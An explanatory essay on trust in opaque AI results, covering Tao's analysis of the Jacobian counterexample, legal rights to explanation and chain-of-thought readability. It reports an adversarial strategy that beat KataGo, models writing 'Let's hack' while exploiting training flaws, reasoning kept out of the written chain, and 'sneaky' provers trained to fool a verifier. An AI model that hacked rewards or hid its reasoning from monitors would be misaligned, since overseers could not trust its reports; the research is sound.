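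The mathematician Terence Tao explains in a blog post, *A digestion of the Jacobian conjecture counterexample* (2026), why a blind search would have been very unlikely to find this map. Three polynomials of degree seven can give a determinant of degree 18, which has 1,329 coefficients besides the constant (the post gives 1,299), and all of them must be zero. Each polynomial has 120 adjustable coefficients, for a total of 360. Even if each coefficient could only be −1, 0 or 1, there would be more than 10¹⁷¹ maps to test.

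Fable must therefore have had a better way to generate candidates, but no record of its reasoning came with the result. In *How to Get a Fable CoT for the Jacobian Conjecture Refutation*, the forum user SonOfLilit had one copy of Fable write hints that led to the map and another copy follow them. This produced one possible route to the counterexample, which may not be the one Fable originally took.

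### What Tao's digestion added

Akhil Mathew, who had suggested the problem to Alpöge, told Roytburg that one can check the result, "but it would be nice to be able to tell a story". Buzzard illustrated the difference with the claim that 131 × 137 is four million. A calculator will show that this is wrong, but a person who knows that the product of two odd numbers is always odd can reject it, and any other even answer to such a question, without calculating.

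Tao looked for a comparable idea behind the counterexample and found it in the multiplication of polynomials. A linear polynomial multiplied by a quadratic one gives a cubic. The cubic (t − 1)(t − 2)(t − 3), for instance, can come from any of three pairs:

- t − 1 and t² − 5t + 6;
- t − 2 and t² − 4t + 3;
- t − 3 and t² − 3t + 2.

Multiplication sends three different pairs to the same cubic, so someone who sees only the cubic can't tell which pair it came from. This is why three points in the counterexample map to the same point.

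One can also double one factor and halve the other without changing the product. Tao removes this freedom by requiring the resultant of the two factors to equal 1. The resultant is a number calculated from their coefficients that is zero exactly when they share a root, so requiring it to be 1 keeps the linear factor's root separate from the quadratic's roots. A slight change to the cubic moves its roots only slightly, so one can still tell which root belongs to the linear factor. The map can therefore be reversed near every point, so its determinant is never zero. Over the complex numbers, a polynomial that is never zero must be constant, which explains the constant determinant without reference to 1,329 cancellations.

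The last step is to turn this into a map on ordinary three-dimensional space. The two factors have five coefficients in total. Fixing the resultant leaves four dimensions, and one further condition on the cubic leaves three. The resulting set is curved and needn't resemble ordinary space. But the possible conditions on the cubic fall into three types, and for one of them a polynomial change of variables turns the set into ordinary three-dimensional space. Tao confirms this by calculation, but calls it a "miracle" and has no completely satisfactory geometric explanation.

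The check had already settled that the conjecture is false. The digestion explained why the points collide and why the determinant is constant, and it replaced more than a thousand apparent coincidences with one. It also lets mathematicians ask whether products of other polynomials lead to similar maps. But it doesn't show how Fable found the counterexample.

The remaining coincidence may have an explanation too. According to the abstract of his talk *Explaining computational phenomena* (Christiano, 2026), the alignment researcher Paul Christiano has presented a formal version of the conjecture that every surprising computational phenomenon has a good explanation. The conjecture is still unproven, and Tao's example shows that an explanation can be much harder to find than a check.

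Some mathematicians want explanations to count for more. At a symposium covered in The Stanford Daily's *Stanford symposium brings together Fields medalists and AI researchers* (2026), Tao argued that the right measure of a proof is whether someone can give a talk about it and take questions. In October 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic each said that one of their AI models had disproved the exponential time hypothesis, which Russell Impagliazzo had helped to propose about 25 years earlier. Impagliazzo then told AFP, in an interview printed in The Standard's *Shock, vindication, regret*, that people who solve a problem also share the thinking that led to the solution, and that this thinking is often worth more than the solution.

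In response to this concern, STOC, a leading conference in theoretical computer science, requires authors for its 2027 meeting to submit a 20-to-30-minute video in which at least one of them explains the work. According to STOC's *Explaining the New Policies*, AI tools now let people write papers on important problems without understanding them, and such authors probably couldn't answer questions at the conference. Reviewers still mainly judge the written paper, and STOC promises in its *Call for Papers* to keep the videos private. The video is a weaker test than Tao's, because an author can rehearse an explanation that an AI system wrote and doesn't have to take questions. The committee describes the new policies as experiments.

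A defender of the view can accept that explanations help people to learn, teach and find the next problem, and still hold that nobody needs one to know that the Jacobian conjecture is false.

### Whether the check tests the right thing

A proof assistant can confirm that a proof establishes a formal statement, but people have to judge whether the statement expresses what they meant. Leo de Moura, a co-founder of Lean, told the Stanford symposium that this will remain a human task. Buzzard added that existing libraries of formal mathematics lack many definitions, and that AI systems may write the missing ones incorrectly, as The Stanford Daily reports.

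A valid proof can be worthless if it relies on a wrong definition. Suppose someone defined "invertible" so that no map could qualify. The map that leaves every point where it is would then be a counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture, and a proof assistant would accept the proof. Ramos and colleagues made this kind of error easier to rule out by stating their definitions of a polynomial, a derivative and an inverse in a few lines each, and by proving that their formal derivatives agree with the ordinary ones.

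Outsiders also need to see the statement that was proved. In October 2026 OpenAI announced a proof that certain quantum field theories, including the theory of the strong nuclear force, exist in a mathematically rigorous sense. The company had waited to announce it until a Lean version of the proof was finished. In *Secret Unified Physics Slop*, the mathematical physicist Peter Woit complained that the press release didn't explain what "existence" meant, which made it hard to know what OpenAI had proved. Readers who couldn't see the theorem got little assurance from the Lean check, though it may have given OpenAI good grounds for confidence.

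### Untrusted search with a trusted verifier

In *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024) propose extending this approach from theorems to AI systems that act in the world. Their proposal has three components. A safety specification describes mathematically which effects are acceptable. A world model describes how the system's actions affect its surroundings. A verifier supplies a certificate that the system meets the specification according to the world model, or at least an upper limit on the probability that it won't. People can then use a system found by an opaque search, because they rely on these components rather than on the search.

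Suppose a search program designs the controller for a warehouse robot, and the specification requires the robot to stop at least 1 metre from any person. In the world model, the robot moves at 2 metres a second and takes 1 second to stop, travelling 1 metre as it brakes, and people walk at up to 1.5 metres a second. While the robot brakes, the gap between it and a person walking towards it can shrink by 2.5 metres. The verifier should therefore accept only controllers that start braking when a person is at least 3.5 metres away.

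If someone runs at the robot at 4 metres a second, the two will cover 5 metres while it brakes, and they will collide. The proof is still valid, but the world model underestimated how fast people move. Dalrymple and colleagues recognise this danger and require the world model to cover every future effect that matters to the specification and, where possible, to overestimate what could happen. For example, the engineers could assume that people sprint, although the robot would then stop more often. Such a model is much harder to write for a system that gives medical advice or manages a company, and Dalrymple and colleagues acknowledge that terms such as "harm" are difficult to define formally.

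They propose this approach because they think testing is not enough. OpenAI and outside testers evaluated ChatGPT for months, but users found ways around its safeguards within a day of its release.

The UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) funded this line of work through a programme that Dalrymple initially led. The programme's original thesis, published in early 2024, was that frontier AI could bring economic benefits in safety-critical fields, as Ammann recalls in the revised version, *Safeguarded AI*. ARIA had planned to fund a dedicated machine-learning team to develop the AI capabilities the programme needed. It dropped this plan in November 2025 because it now expected many of those capabilities to arrive soon without its help (ARIA, 2025). According to ARIA's *Safeguarded AI*, the programme has since concentrated on tools for mathematical assurance and their use in cybersecurity,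 and Dalrymple is now its technical adviser.

The change is consistent with the original argument. If nobody has to trust the search, the programme can leave it to commercial AI models and spend its money on the verifier. Cybersecurity is also an easier place to start, because the rules of a programming language define what a program does far more precisely than any model describes people in a warehouse. Success there would not show that the approach works where the world model is the main difficulty.

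### Reliability without understanding

Many choices by search-and-filter systems have no certificate. The retailer can check that site A passed every filter and had the highest score, but no calculation can prove that it will be the best place for a warehouse. In such cases, defenders of the view have to appeal to the system's reliability.

Durán and Formanek (2018), in *Grounds for trust*, defend this position for computer simulations. Nearly all large simulations are opaque, meaning that people can't access and check every step that justifies the result. Durán and Formanek draw on the philosopher Alvin Goldman, who held that a belief is justified if it comes from a process that tends to produce true beliefs. In Goldman's example, a good espresso makes it more likely that the next cup will be good if it came from a reliable machine, but not if it was a lucky cup from a bad one.

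Goldman didn't require people to have grounds for thinking that the process is reliable. Durán and Formanek do, and they name four sources of such grounds:

- verification that the program solves its equations correctly, and validation of its results against measurements;
- robustness analysis, which tests whether different models give the same result;
- the history of successes and failures;
- expert knowledge, which they consider weak on its own.

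Each source must itself be reliable, and Durán and Formanek admit they can't say where this chain of justification ends. Their example of robustness analysis shows how a source can fall short. Researchers compared two simulations of an epidemic in Italy, one that represented individual people and one that tracked movement between areas. If models this different agree, a quirk in one is unlikely to be the reason. But the researchers gave both the same starting conditions, so a mistake in those would have affected both.

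The philosopher Alex John London made a similar case for medicine in *Artificial Intelligence and Black-Box Medical Decisions* (2019). Doctors prescribed aspirin for decades before anyone knew how it worked, and they still prescribe lithium for bipolar disorder without a settled explanation of how it works. Medical theories have often been wrong, so a plausible mechanism can give false confidence. London therefore argued that regulators should put more weight on whether a system is accurate in a well-defined task than on whether anyone can explain it.

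London's comparison is persuasive, but it depends on the quality of the trials. A good trial compares outcomes for patients who got the treatment with outcomes for patients who didn't. A hiring system rarely has an equivalent, because the employer never learns how well the rejected applicants would have done. Even a good trial supports a treatment only for patients like those in the trial.

A clean record can also be weaker evidence than it seems. Dalrymple and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car that travels a million miles without needing help, which suggests fewer than one failure per million miles. But a car that averages one failure per million miles still has a 37% chance of completing that distance without one. Ruling out that rate with 95% confidence would take about three million miles without a failure. Dalrymple and colleagues add that conditions may change, for example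 if other drivers become more aggressive once they are used to self-driving cars.

### A blind spot in Go programs

Go programs had one of the best track records in AI when researchers found that people could beat them with a strange strategy. By 2022 the strongest programs had been beating professional players for years. One of them, KataGo, combines a neural network with Monte Carlo tree search and had trained by playing millions of games against itself.

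Wang, Gleave and colleagues trained a second program solely to beat KataGo. *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2023) reports that it won more than 97% of its games against KataGo when KataGo was playing at a superhuman level. The attacking program was so bad at ordinary Go that amateurs could beat it. It won by letting KataGo surround a small group of its stones, then surrounding the ring KataGo had built. KataGo treated the ring as safe until it was too late to save it. Kellin Pelrine, a strong amateur player and one of the researchers, learned the strategy and, without computer help during play, won 14 of 15 games against a program based on KataGo. Other leading Go programs had the same weakness.

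By most of Durán and Formanek's standards, KataGo had looked reliable. It had an excellent record, experts trusted it, and similar programs agreed with its judgements. But that record came from games in which neither side tried to build these rings, so the record was poor evidence about positions that contained them. A reliable process is likely to succeed again in similar situations, but the opponent chose a dissimilar one. Deeper search reduced the problem but didn't remove it, because the search used the same network to judge positions.

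Developers then tried to repair the weakness. Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, tested three defences: training KataGo on hand-made examples of the attack, alternating many rounds of attack and retraining, and replacing the network with one of a different design. Some stopped the original attack, but newly trained attackers won most of their games against every defended program, including about nine in ten against the version trained on hand-made examples.

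These defences had passed the obvious check of replaying the known attack. To rule out other attacks, the developers would have needed a guarantee that covers untried positions, because Go has far too many positions to test them all. Users can still reasonably trust such a program in ordinary games, where it has a long record and its opponents are trying to play well. That record is much weaker grounds for trust when someone has a reason to look for the program's mistakes, as a job applicant might with a hiring system or an attacker with a security filter.

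## The view that people affected by a decision are owed reasons

A good track record may satisfy an employer who uses a hiring system, but it doesn't help an applicant whom the system rejected by mistake. A system that is right 99% of the time makes about 1,000 mistakes in 100,000 applications, and the people affected can't tell that their decisions were wrong. Some philosophers and lawmakers therefore hold that people are owed reasons for important decisions about them, however well the system performs overall.

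### Informed self-advocacy

Vredenburgh (2022), in *The Right to Explanation*, bases this claim on people's interest in "informed self-advocacy", which means being able to influence the rules they live under, plan how to meet them, and get mistakes and unfair treatment put right. Josef K., in Kafka's novel *The Trial*, can do none of these things, because officials arrest and execute him without telling him the charge. In a real case, the school system in Washington, D.C., used a complex, proprietary model to help decide which teachers to fire, and the teachers could find nobody to explain the results.

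Vredenburgh treats a right as a limit on what decision-makers may do. The limit must protect an important and widely shared interest, and do so better than the alternatives would, without imposing too great a burden. The interest is important when people can't realistically avoid an institution that has power over them, such as the courts or the labour market. It would be unfair to punish people under rules they had no chance to follow, or to make them compete for jobs when only some applicants know what employers look for.

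One objection is that people need only evidence of unfair treatment, which is easier to provide than an explanation. Kyle Behm, who had bipolar disorder, was turned down for several low-skill service jobs in 2012 and 2013. A friend told him that he had scored "red", the lowest result, on a personality test. That was enough for his father, a retired lawyer, to file a discrimination complaint. Vredenburgh replies that most applicants have no lawyer in the family, and that people without expert knowledge often can't see what is wrong with a criterion. Someone rejected over a credit score may not know that the employer took it as a sign of trustworthiness, or that it is a doubtful sign.

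Vredenburgh therefore wants decision-makers to explain their general rules and the reasons for them, and to tell people what usually leads to success. This would answer the site C owner's remaining question of why the flood limit is 1%. Explaining the rules can also expose errors. An Australian government program looked for welfare overpayments by spreading each person's yearly income evenly over the year. Someone who earned $2,000 a fortnight for half the year and nothing for the other half would appear to have earned $1,000 every fortnight, including those in which they rightly claimed benefits. Once campaigners publicised the method, people could challenge their debts without a detailed account of their own case.

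Knowing the general rules helps less when the error concerns one person's data. If the software misread an applicant's employment dates, explaining the experience requirement won't reveal the mistake. Vredenburgh proposes free help from experts who, like caseworkers in a welfare office, can spot mistakes by comparing many cases. These experts would still need to see what the system recorded.

Vredenburgh also accepts that a simple account of a complex model may be somewhat inaccurate, and allows more inaccuracy when a decision distributes benefits than when it imposes harms or withholds something people are entitled to. On this approach, a lender should explain every refusal of credit, but an employer may have to explain its hiring process only when there is evidence of discrimination, because a single job application matters less. Vredenburgh takes no position on whether most hiring decisions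 require an explanation. The case for requiring one is stronger if many employers use the same software, since the same mistake can then keep an applicant from getting dozens of jobs.

*No right to an explanation* argues that people have no such right in most cases, or for most kinds of explanation. The dispute is partly about whether explanations are necessary. If independent audits and a good appeals process protected applicants equally well, Vredenburgh's argument would fail by its own standard. But applicants who don't know why they were rejected will find it hard to decide whether to appeal.

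### Whether machines face a double standard

Recruiters often reject people without giving reasons, and may not know their own reasons. Zerilli, Knott and colleagues (2019), in *Transparency in Algorithmic and Human Decision-Making*, review evidence that much human decision-making has similar problems. They worry that critics overestimate how transparent people are, and so hold automated decisions to an unrealistically high standard. Young (2022) reports that the psychologist Andrea Bonezzi and colleagues similarly think people object less to opaque human decisions because they wrongly believe they understand them.

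In *Against the Double Standard Argument in AI Ethics*, Hill breaks the double standard argument into two premises. The first is that opaque AI systems are at least as transparent as human deciders, and the second is that, if so, the demand for more transparency from AI is mistaken. Hill objects that even if the first premise is true, the second is open to doubt, because people could reasonably demand more transparency from both AI and humans. Vredenburgh's case for a right to explanation covers human bureaucracies as well as algorithms, so it involves no double standard. Günther and Kasirzadeh, in *Algorithmic and human decision making*, defend a higher standard for algorithms than for humans in two kinds of situation.

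There is also a practical reason to ask for more explanation from search-and-filter systems than from recruiters, because reasons are easier to get from the systems. An engineer can change one fact in an application and rerun the system, but nobody can rerun a recruiter's first impression. The double-standard objection still has some force as a warning about policy. If the law requires costly explanations only for decisions made by software, employers may go back to recruiters who explain even less.

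### Two rejected applicants

Before anyone applies, a hiring system may search a database of CVs for people to invite. A person the search misses never receives a rejection, so they have no reason to ask for an explanation. Applicants go through the usual filters and scorer.

Suppose 1,200 people apply to manage a depot. The first filter removes 150 who have no right to work in the country, and the second removes 450 with less than 36 months' experience. The scorer ranks the other 600 by

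score = 0.5 × experience points + 0.3 × test result + 0.2 × CV match,

where each part runs from 0 to 100 and a learned model supplies the CV match. A recruiter then reads only the top 30 applications. The lowest score among those is 68.0.

Ana has 41 months' experience, but the software recorded 14 because her CV gave no end date for her last job. The employer could tell her that it requires 36 months and that its system recorded 14. She could then correct the error. She would have passed the filter with the right figure, but she might still not have reached the top 30.

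Ben passed both filters, with 70 experience points, a test result of 50 and a CV match of 55, for a score of 61.0. The employer could tell him that a test result of 74 would have raised his score to 68.2 and put him on the list. This is good advice because it gives him something to work on, although he may need a higher score for the next vacancy if it attracts stronger applicants. It would also be true to tell him that a CV match of 91 would have been enough, but this would not be good advice, because he might achieve that by copying phrases from the job advertisement, which would not make him a better manager.

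### What the EU Court of Justice requires

In the EU, Ana and Ben could rely on the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR). It entitles people to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in decisions that rest solely on automated processing and have legal or similarly significant effects. Its preamble gives online recruitment without human intervention as an example. The leading ruling on this right is *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (C-203/22, 2025), from the Court of Justice of the European Union.

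A mobile phone company refused a customer a contract costing €10 a month because an automated assessment by Dun & Bradstreet rated her as not creditworthy. When she asked why, Dun & Bradstreet gave her a score that indicated very good credit and told her that it had weighted certain socio-demographic data equally. An expert appointed by a Vienna court thought she should receive her data, the mathematical formula, the value assigned to her for each factor, and the ranges within which different data receive the same value.

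The CJEU held that she had "a genuine right to an explanation" of how the system worked and of its result. The explanation must be concise and intelligible, and must cover the procedure and principles actually applied to her data. Neither a complex formula nor a detailed description of every step is enough, because an ordinary person could not readily understand either. The company must explain the system even if it is complex. The CJEU added that, for a profile such as this one, the Vienna court could find it sufficient to tell the customer how far different personal data would have changed the result.

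According to the CJEU, the right to an explanation exists so that people can express their view and contest the decision. This is close to Vredenburgh's argument from accountability, but Vredenburgh wants general rules with reasons for them, whereas the ruling doesn't require the company to show that its criteria are good.

Ana and Ben's rejections look fully automated, because no recruiter read their applications. This is less clear when a recruiter rejects someone after seeing their low score. According to the law firm Arthur Cox's *how much information needs to be provided to data subjects*, the CJEU held in the earlier *SCHUFA* case that producing a score can itself be an automated decision if a third party "draws strongly" on it when deciding whether to enter into a contract. That reasoning could also cover a ranking that recruiters almost always follow.

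### Article 86 of the AI Act

The EU's AI Act adds a right to an explanation even when a decision isn't fully automated. Under the AI Act Service Desk's *Article 86*, a person can ask for an explanation if an organisation based the decision on output from certain high-risk AI systems. The decision must have legal or similarly significant effects that the person considers harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights. The organisation, in this case the employer, must then give "clear and meaningful explanations" of the system's role in the procedure and of the main elements of the decision.

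Article 86 applies only where EU law does not already provide the same right. The research programme AlgoSoc therefore expects it to have limited practical effect alongside the GDPR. In hiring, it would mainly be useful to applicants whom a recruiter rejected with the help of an AI system. BEUC's *Consumers’ right to explanation under AI decision making* (2026), a position paper from a federation of European consumer groups, argues that the CJEU's account of a meaningful explanation should also apply to Article 86 because the wording is similar. This is plausible, but the ruling interpreted only the GDPR.

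Article 86 falls under the Act's general start date of 2 August 2026, which the amending regulation of July 2026, published on EUR-Lex, did not change. The amendment did postpone the rules that classify systems as high-risk, along with most duties attached to them. For hiring and the other uses listed in Annex III, those rules now start on 2 December 2027, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline*. Article 86 therefore formally applies, but an employer could argue that no hiring system legally counts as high-risk until the classification rules apply.

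Another amended provision may delay the right further. Under it, the Act applies to operators of high-risk systems already in use before the postponed date only if the design changes significantly after that date. Read literally, this would let a private employer keep using an older, unchanged hiring system without having to give explanations under Article 86. The GDPR right has no such exception, so for now it is the safer basis for a request.

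### Reasons for refusing credit in the United States

US law required lenders to give reasons for refusing credit long before the current debate about AI. Under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act and its implementing rule, Regulation B, a lender that refuses credit must give the specific principal reasons or tell the applicant how to obtain them. The lender cannot just say that the applicant failed to reach a qualifying score or meet its internal standards. According to the official commentary on the rule, giving more than four reasons is unlikely to help the applicant, and lenders need not explain how or why a factor counted against the applicant.

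The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau applied this duty to complex models in two pieces of guidance. In 2022 it said that lenders may not use a model so complex that they can't identify the specific reasons for a refusal. In 2023 it added that lenders may not pick the closest reason on a sample form if it doesn't reflect the actual reason. The guidance only interprets the duty, which comes from the Act and Regulation B, so lenders would still have to give specific reasons if the Bureau withdrew the guidance.

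### Lawsuits over hiring software

US employers have no comparable general duty to tell applicants why they rejected them, although Young notes that some states require companies that use hiring algorithms to explain the steps of the process. Federal discrimination law relies mainly on statistics. Regulators treat a selection rate below 80% of the highest group's rate as a warning sign. If a system shortlists 5% of men and 3.5% of women, the ratio is 70%, and the employer may have to justify the process as a whole. A rejected woman may still not learn why she was rejected.

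The best-known case is *Mobley v. Workday*. Derek Mobley, a Black man over 40 who has anxiety and depression, sued the software company Workday in 2023 after more than 100 unsuccessful applications to employers that used its products. In 2024 a federal judge in California let the case continue on the theory that Workday had acted as the employers' agent. In May 2025 the judge allowed the age claim to proceed on behalf of other applicants aged 40 and over. That ruling did not decide whether the software discriminates, and Workday denies that it does.

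Mobley had to infer that software had rejected him, using circumstantial evidence such as a rejection that arrived at 1:50 a.m., less than an hour after he applied. A lawsuit can force a company to disclose far more, but it may take years, and few applicants have a hundred rejections to cite as evidence.

In January 2026, job applicants in California sued another company, Eightfold AI, on different legal grounds. They argue that its scores are consumer reports, like those from credit bureaus. If the courts agree, applicants would have a right to see the reports and dispute errors in them. That right would help someone like Ana, whose problem is a missing date, more than a discrimination claim would.

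### Which explanations would meet the legal tests

None of these laws prescribes a technique, but they favour some forms of explanation over others.

| Explanation | GDPR | Article 86 | US credit law |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full search record | No, because it is neither concise nor easy to understand | Probably not, for the same reason | No, because it doesn't single out the main reasons |
| Counterfactual | Possibly enough for a profile | Only in part, because it leaves out the system's role | Not on its own, because the smallest change may not concern the main reason |
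| Paragraph written afterwards | Yes, if it is clear and describes the procedure actually applied | Yes, if it covers the system's role and the main elements | Yes, if it gives the actual main reasons |

A single entry in the record may be what the applicant needs, even though the full record fails as an explanation. Ana's entry lists the filter that removed her and the figure it used. An employer that deletes such records will also find it harder to show that its explanations are accurate.

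Counterfactuals fit the CJEU's ruling well, because the court mentioned that kind of information with approval, but they fit US credit law less well. Suppose a lender requires 100 points and an applicant has 95, having lost 40 points for late payments and 5 for a short time in the current job. The smallest change that would win approval is staying in the job longer, so a lender that gave only the counterfactual would leave out the main reason for the refusal, which is the late payments.

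The commentary on Regulation B instead suggests finding the factors on which the applicant fell furthest below the average of a comparison group. That group can be all applicants or those who only just passed, so even the "main" reason depends partly on which group the lender chooses.

A paragraph in plain words is the easiest form of explanation to read, but also the easiest to get wrong. Dun & Bradstreet's statement about equal weighting was short and clear, but it did not explain why a customer with an apparently excellent score had failed. The CJEU held that the company must explain how it had reached the result of the actual profiling. A language model could write a fluent paragraph for every rejected applicant, but under any of these laws the employer or lender would first have to establish that the stated reason was the real one.

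### Trade secrets and other people's data

Companies often object that an explanation would reveal how their product works. Dun & Bradstreet made this objection, and Austrian law generally excluded access that would compromise a trade secret. The CJEU held that EU law does not allow such a blanket exclusion. A company that considers the information protected must give it to the data protection authority or a court, which weighs the interests in each case and decides how much the person may see.

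The form of the explanation also affects how much a company has to reveal. The employer can tell Ben what test result he would have needed without showing him the weights or the model behind the CV match. But if the employer answers many such questions, applicants could work out the weights by comparing the answers.

Explaining a decision without disclosing other people's data is harder in hiring than in credit, because applicants compete for a limited number of places. If Ben asks why a particular person made the shortlist and he didn't, a full answer would disclose that person's test result and work history. The employer can avoid this by giving Ben only the lowest successful score, but he then has to trust that the figure is correct.

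The expert in the Dun & Bradstreet case had proposed that the company supply a list of scores calculated under the same rule in the six months before and after the customer's score, so that such figures could be checked. The CJEU did not give individuals a general right to such a list. Other people's data are subject to the same balancing as trade secrets, so in a disputed case the authority or court may be able to check the explanation against other applicants' scores even when the applicant cannot.

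## The view that systems should reason in words, and what this costs

An employer that has a language model explain each rejection afterwards must check every explanation against what the hiring system did. Some researchers hope to avoid this checking with systems that reach their answers by reasoning in words. A modern language model usually writes out its working, called its chain of thought, before it answers. An applicant, a judge or an engineer can read that text without knowing anything about visit counts or neural networks.

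### The case for words

Suppose a language model recommends warehouse site A and writes that the fuel saved by the shorter drive over ten years will outweigh site B's lower price. The retailer's staff can see which claim the recommendation depends on. If the model assumed an outdated fuel price, they can correct that line and have the model continue from there. A search record of 700 visits and a 62% win rate has no such line to correct.

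Korbak, Balesni and colleagues (2025), in *Chain of Thought Monitorability*, add an argument based on how language models work. Nearly all leading models are transformers, which pass each piece of text through a fixed stack of layers. Information moves only up the stack, so a result from a high layer can reach the lower ones only if the model writes it down and then reads it. A calculation with more successive steps than the stack allows must therefore pass through the text, much as a person needs paper for long multiplication. Korbak and colleagues conclude that transformers must use the chain of thought as working memory on sufficiently difficult tasks, and that people can by default understand it. For example, when models exploited flaws in their training, their chains often included phrases such as "Let's hack".

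On such tasks the text helps to produce the answer, unlike a paragraph written afterwards. But a model can still do part of its reasoning in its layers without writing it down, and Korbak and colleagues expect fewer tasks to require written reasoning as models improve. Experiments are needed to test whether the text is faithful. *A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2025) treats that question separately from whether a person could follow the text.

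Readers also need access to the reasoning text. According to *Beyond Training* (2026), OpenAI's reasoning models return only summaries of their chains of thought. Anthropic offers the raw text, a summary written by a model, or no readable text. Google displays the full text in its own console, but programs that call its models receive only a cryptographic signature. A user who sees only a summary is again reading an account written after the reasoning took place.

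### Selection among chains of thought

The contrast with silent search is less clear when a system writes many chains of reasoning and returns one. The language model generates the chains, a filter removes those that don't end in a usable answer, and a second model, often called a verifier, scores the rest.

Suppose someone asks such a system how many parcels are left in a van that sets out with 240, delivers a third of them in the morning and a quarter of the rest in the afternoon. The system samples six chains of reasoning.

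| Chain | Working | Answer | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A third of 240 is 80, which leaves 160. A quarter of 160 is 40, which leaves 120. | 120 | 0.81 |
| 2 | Two thirds remain at noon and three quarters of those at the end, which makes half of 240. | 120 | 0.74 |
| 3 | A third of 240 is 80 and a quarter is 60, so the van has delivered 140. | 100 | 0.86 |
| 4 | After the morning 160 remain, and a quarter of 160 is 40. | 40 | 0.35 |
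| 5 | The same as chain 1, after a false start. | 120 | 0.62 |
| 6 | Stops before it reaches an answer. | None | Filtered out |

The system returns chain 3, which is wrong. A careful reader can find the mistake, because the chain takes a quarter of all the parcels when it should take a quarter of the rest. A bare score would not have made that possible. But chain 3 contains only an argument for 100 and doesn't explain why the system preferred it to chain 1. The system chose between them by comparing their scores, 0.86 and 0.81, rather than their arguments, just as the warehouse system compared 57.0 with 56.5.

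Another selection rule, self-consistency, returns the most common answer, which here is the correct 120. It selects 120 because three of the five surviving chains agree on it, but none of the chains contains that fact. Chains 1 and 2 reach 120 through different steps, and the system could show the user either one, though neither decided the result by itself.

The selection step can matter more than the quality of the best chain. In *Tree of Thoughts*, Yao, Yu and colleagues (2023) tested GPT-4, then the leading model, on the Game of 24, a puzzle in which the player combines four numbers with basic arithmetic to make 24. They sampled 100 chains for each of 100 puzzles. Picking the best chain by checking it against the rules solved 49% of the puzzles, while picking the most common answer solved 9%.

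*Complex Problem Solving in Large Language Models* (Cai, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes this division of labour in general terms. Reasoning proposes the next steps, and a separate control process selects which to keep, check or abandon. A chain of thought records the proposals, so reading it may reveal little about the control process. The paper also points out that sampling more chains can reduce random errors but not errors the chains share. If the model usually misreads "a quarter of the rest", a hundred more chains will make the wrong answer more likely to win the vote.

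*A Survey of Frontiers in LLM Reasoning* (2025) reports that some verifiers write comments as well as scores. A comment on chain 3 might explain why its score was so high, if the comment accurately reflects what produced the score. But it would explain only that chain. In the warehouse case, one chain might recommend site A for its short drive and another might recommend site B for its low price, and every statement in both might be correct. If the system selected the first chain, the board would read good reasons for A without learning that the system had also written equally good reasons for B.

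### Reasoning in a tree

Yao and colleagues proposed making the search itself readable, with each position in the search tree a partial solution in words or equations. A language model generates possible next steps and evaluates how promising each resulting position is. An ordinary search algorithm uses these evaluations to decide which branches to extend.

For the numbers 4, 9, 10 and 13, one branch starts with 13 − 9 = 4, which leaves 4, 4 and 10, then takes 10 − 4 = 6 and 4 × 6 = 24. At each step, the model rates every position three times as "sure", "maybe" or "impossible", and the search keeps the five best. This method solved 74% of the puzzles, while a single chain of thought solved 4%.

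Yao and colleagues write that the method makes decisions more interpretable because it uses "readable, high-level language reasoning". They did not test this on readers, but their analysis of crossword puzzles supports it. The model sometimes rejected a branch that contained correct words, as when it took "agend", an obsolete form of "agendum", for a misspelling of "agenda". When the researchers turned off this pruning, the search found the full solution to three puzzles it had previously failed to solve. Anyone with a dictionary can understand that error, whereas in basic MCTS the only explanation for a neglected branch is its low average score.

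The tree can also contain comparisons. When Yao and colleagues had the model write short passages, it drafted five plans, compared them and voted for the most promising. This comparison is a contrastive explanation, which a single chain lacks. But the system tallied five votes, each with its own analysis, so two votes for the same plan might rest on different reasons.

A search tree written as text doesn't always contain reasons. *Mastering Board Games by External and Internal Planning with Language Models* (2024) describes two ways to combine a language model with search. In one, the model guides an external MCTS program, and in the other, it writes out a search tree itself. *Beyond Accuracy* (2025) reports that this work reached grandmaster level at chess with a search budget closer to that of human players. The written tree only records the search in another format, so a player who wants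 to know the idea behind a move still has to work it out from the lines of play.

### Prover-verifier games

A chain of thought is useful only to a reader who can follow it, and training can make it harder to follow. In *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs* (2024), Kirchner, Chen and colleagues trained a GPT-4-family model on school mathematics and rewarded it only for correct final answers. Its accuracy rose, but it began to solve each question in several ways at once, and its solutions later became largely unintelligible. People given 45 seconds to judge each solution became slower and less accurate.

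To keep the solutions readable, Kirchner and colleagues set up a game between a large model, the prover, which writes solutions, and a much smaller model, the verifier, which scores how likely each solution is to be correct. In the main experiment, the verifier was trained with a thousandth of the prover's computation. Before each problem, the prover receives one of two roles. It should write a solution that the verifier accepts, which must be correct if its role is "helpful" and wrong if its role is "sneaky".

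A perfect result would be both complete and sound. Completeness means the helpful prover always gives correct solutions and the verifier accepts them. Soundness means the verifier rejects every incorrect solution, even from a prover trying to fool it. The experiment was designed to approximate both.

Training runs in rounds:

1. The researchers train the verifier to tell correct solutions from incorrect ones, using examples from the provers of all earlier rounds.
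2. They then train the prover against that verifier, in both roles.
3. The new solutions, including the sneaky ones, become examples for the next verifier.

The version that worked best gives each solution the reward

c × h × V if V > 0, and −1 otherwise.

Here c is 1 for a correct solution and −1 for an incorrect one, h is 1 for the helpful role and −1 for the sneaky role, and V is the amount by which the verifier's score exceeds the average for that batch. A sneaky solution that is wrong but convincing gets (−1) × (−1) × V = V. A helpful solution that is correct but scores below average gets −1, so the prover can't do well with correct solutions that the verifier can't follow.

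Over the rounds, the helpful prover became more accurate, while sneaky provers needed more training to find mistakes that the verifier would miss, and those mistakes became subtler. Kirchner and colleagues then collected almost 16,000 judgements of solutions from 75 people working under the 45-second limit. Their judgements became faster and more accurate as the rounds went on. By the end, people could check the helpful prover's solutions about as well as the original model's, although the helpful prover solved many more problems. It was surprising that training against a small model helped people, since nobody had rewarded the prover for pleasing a human reader.

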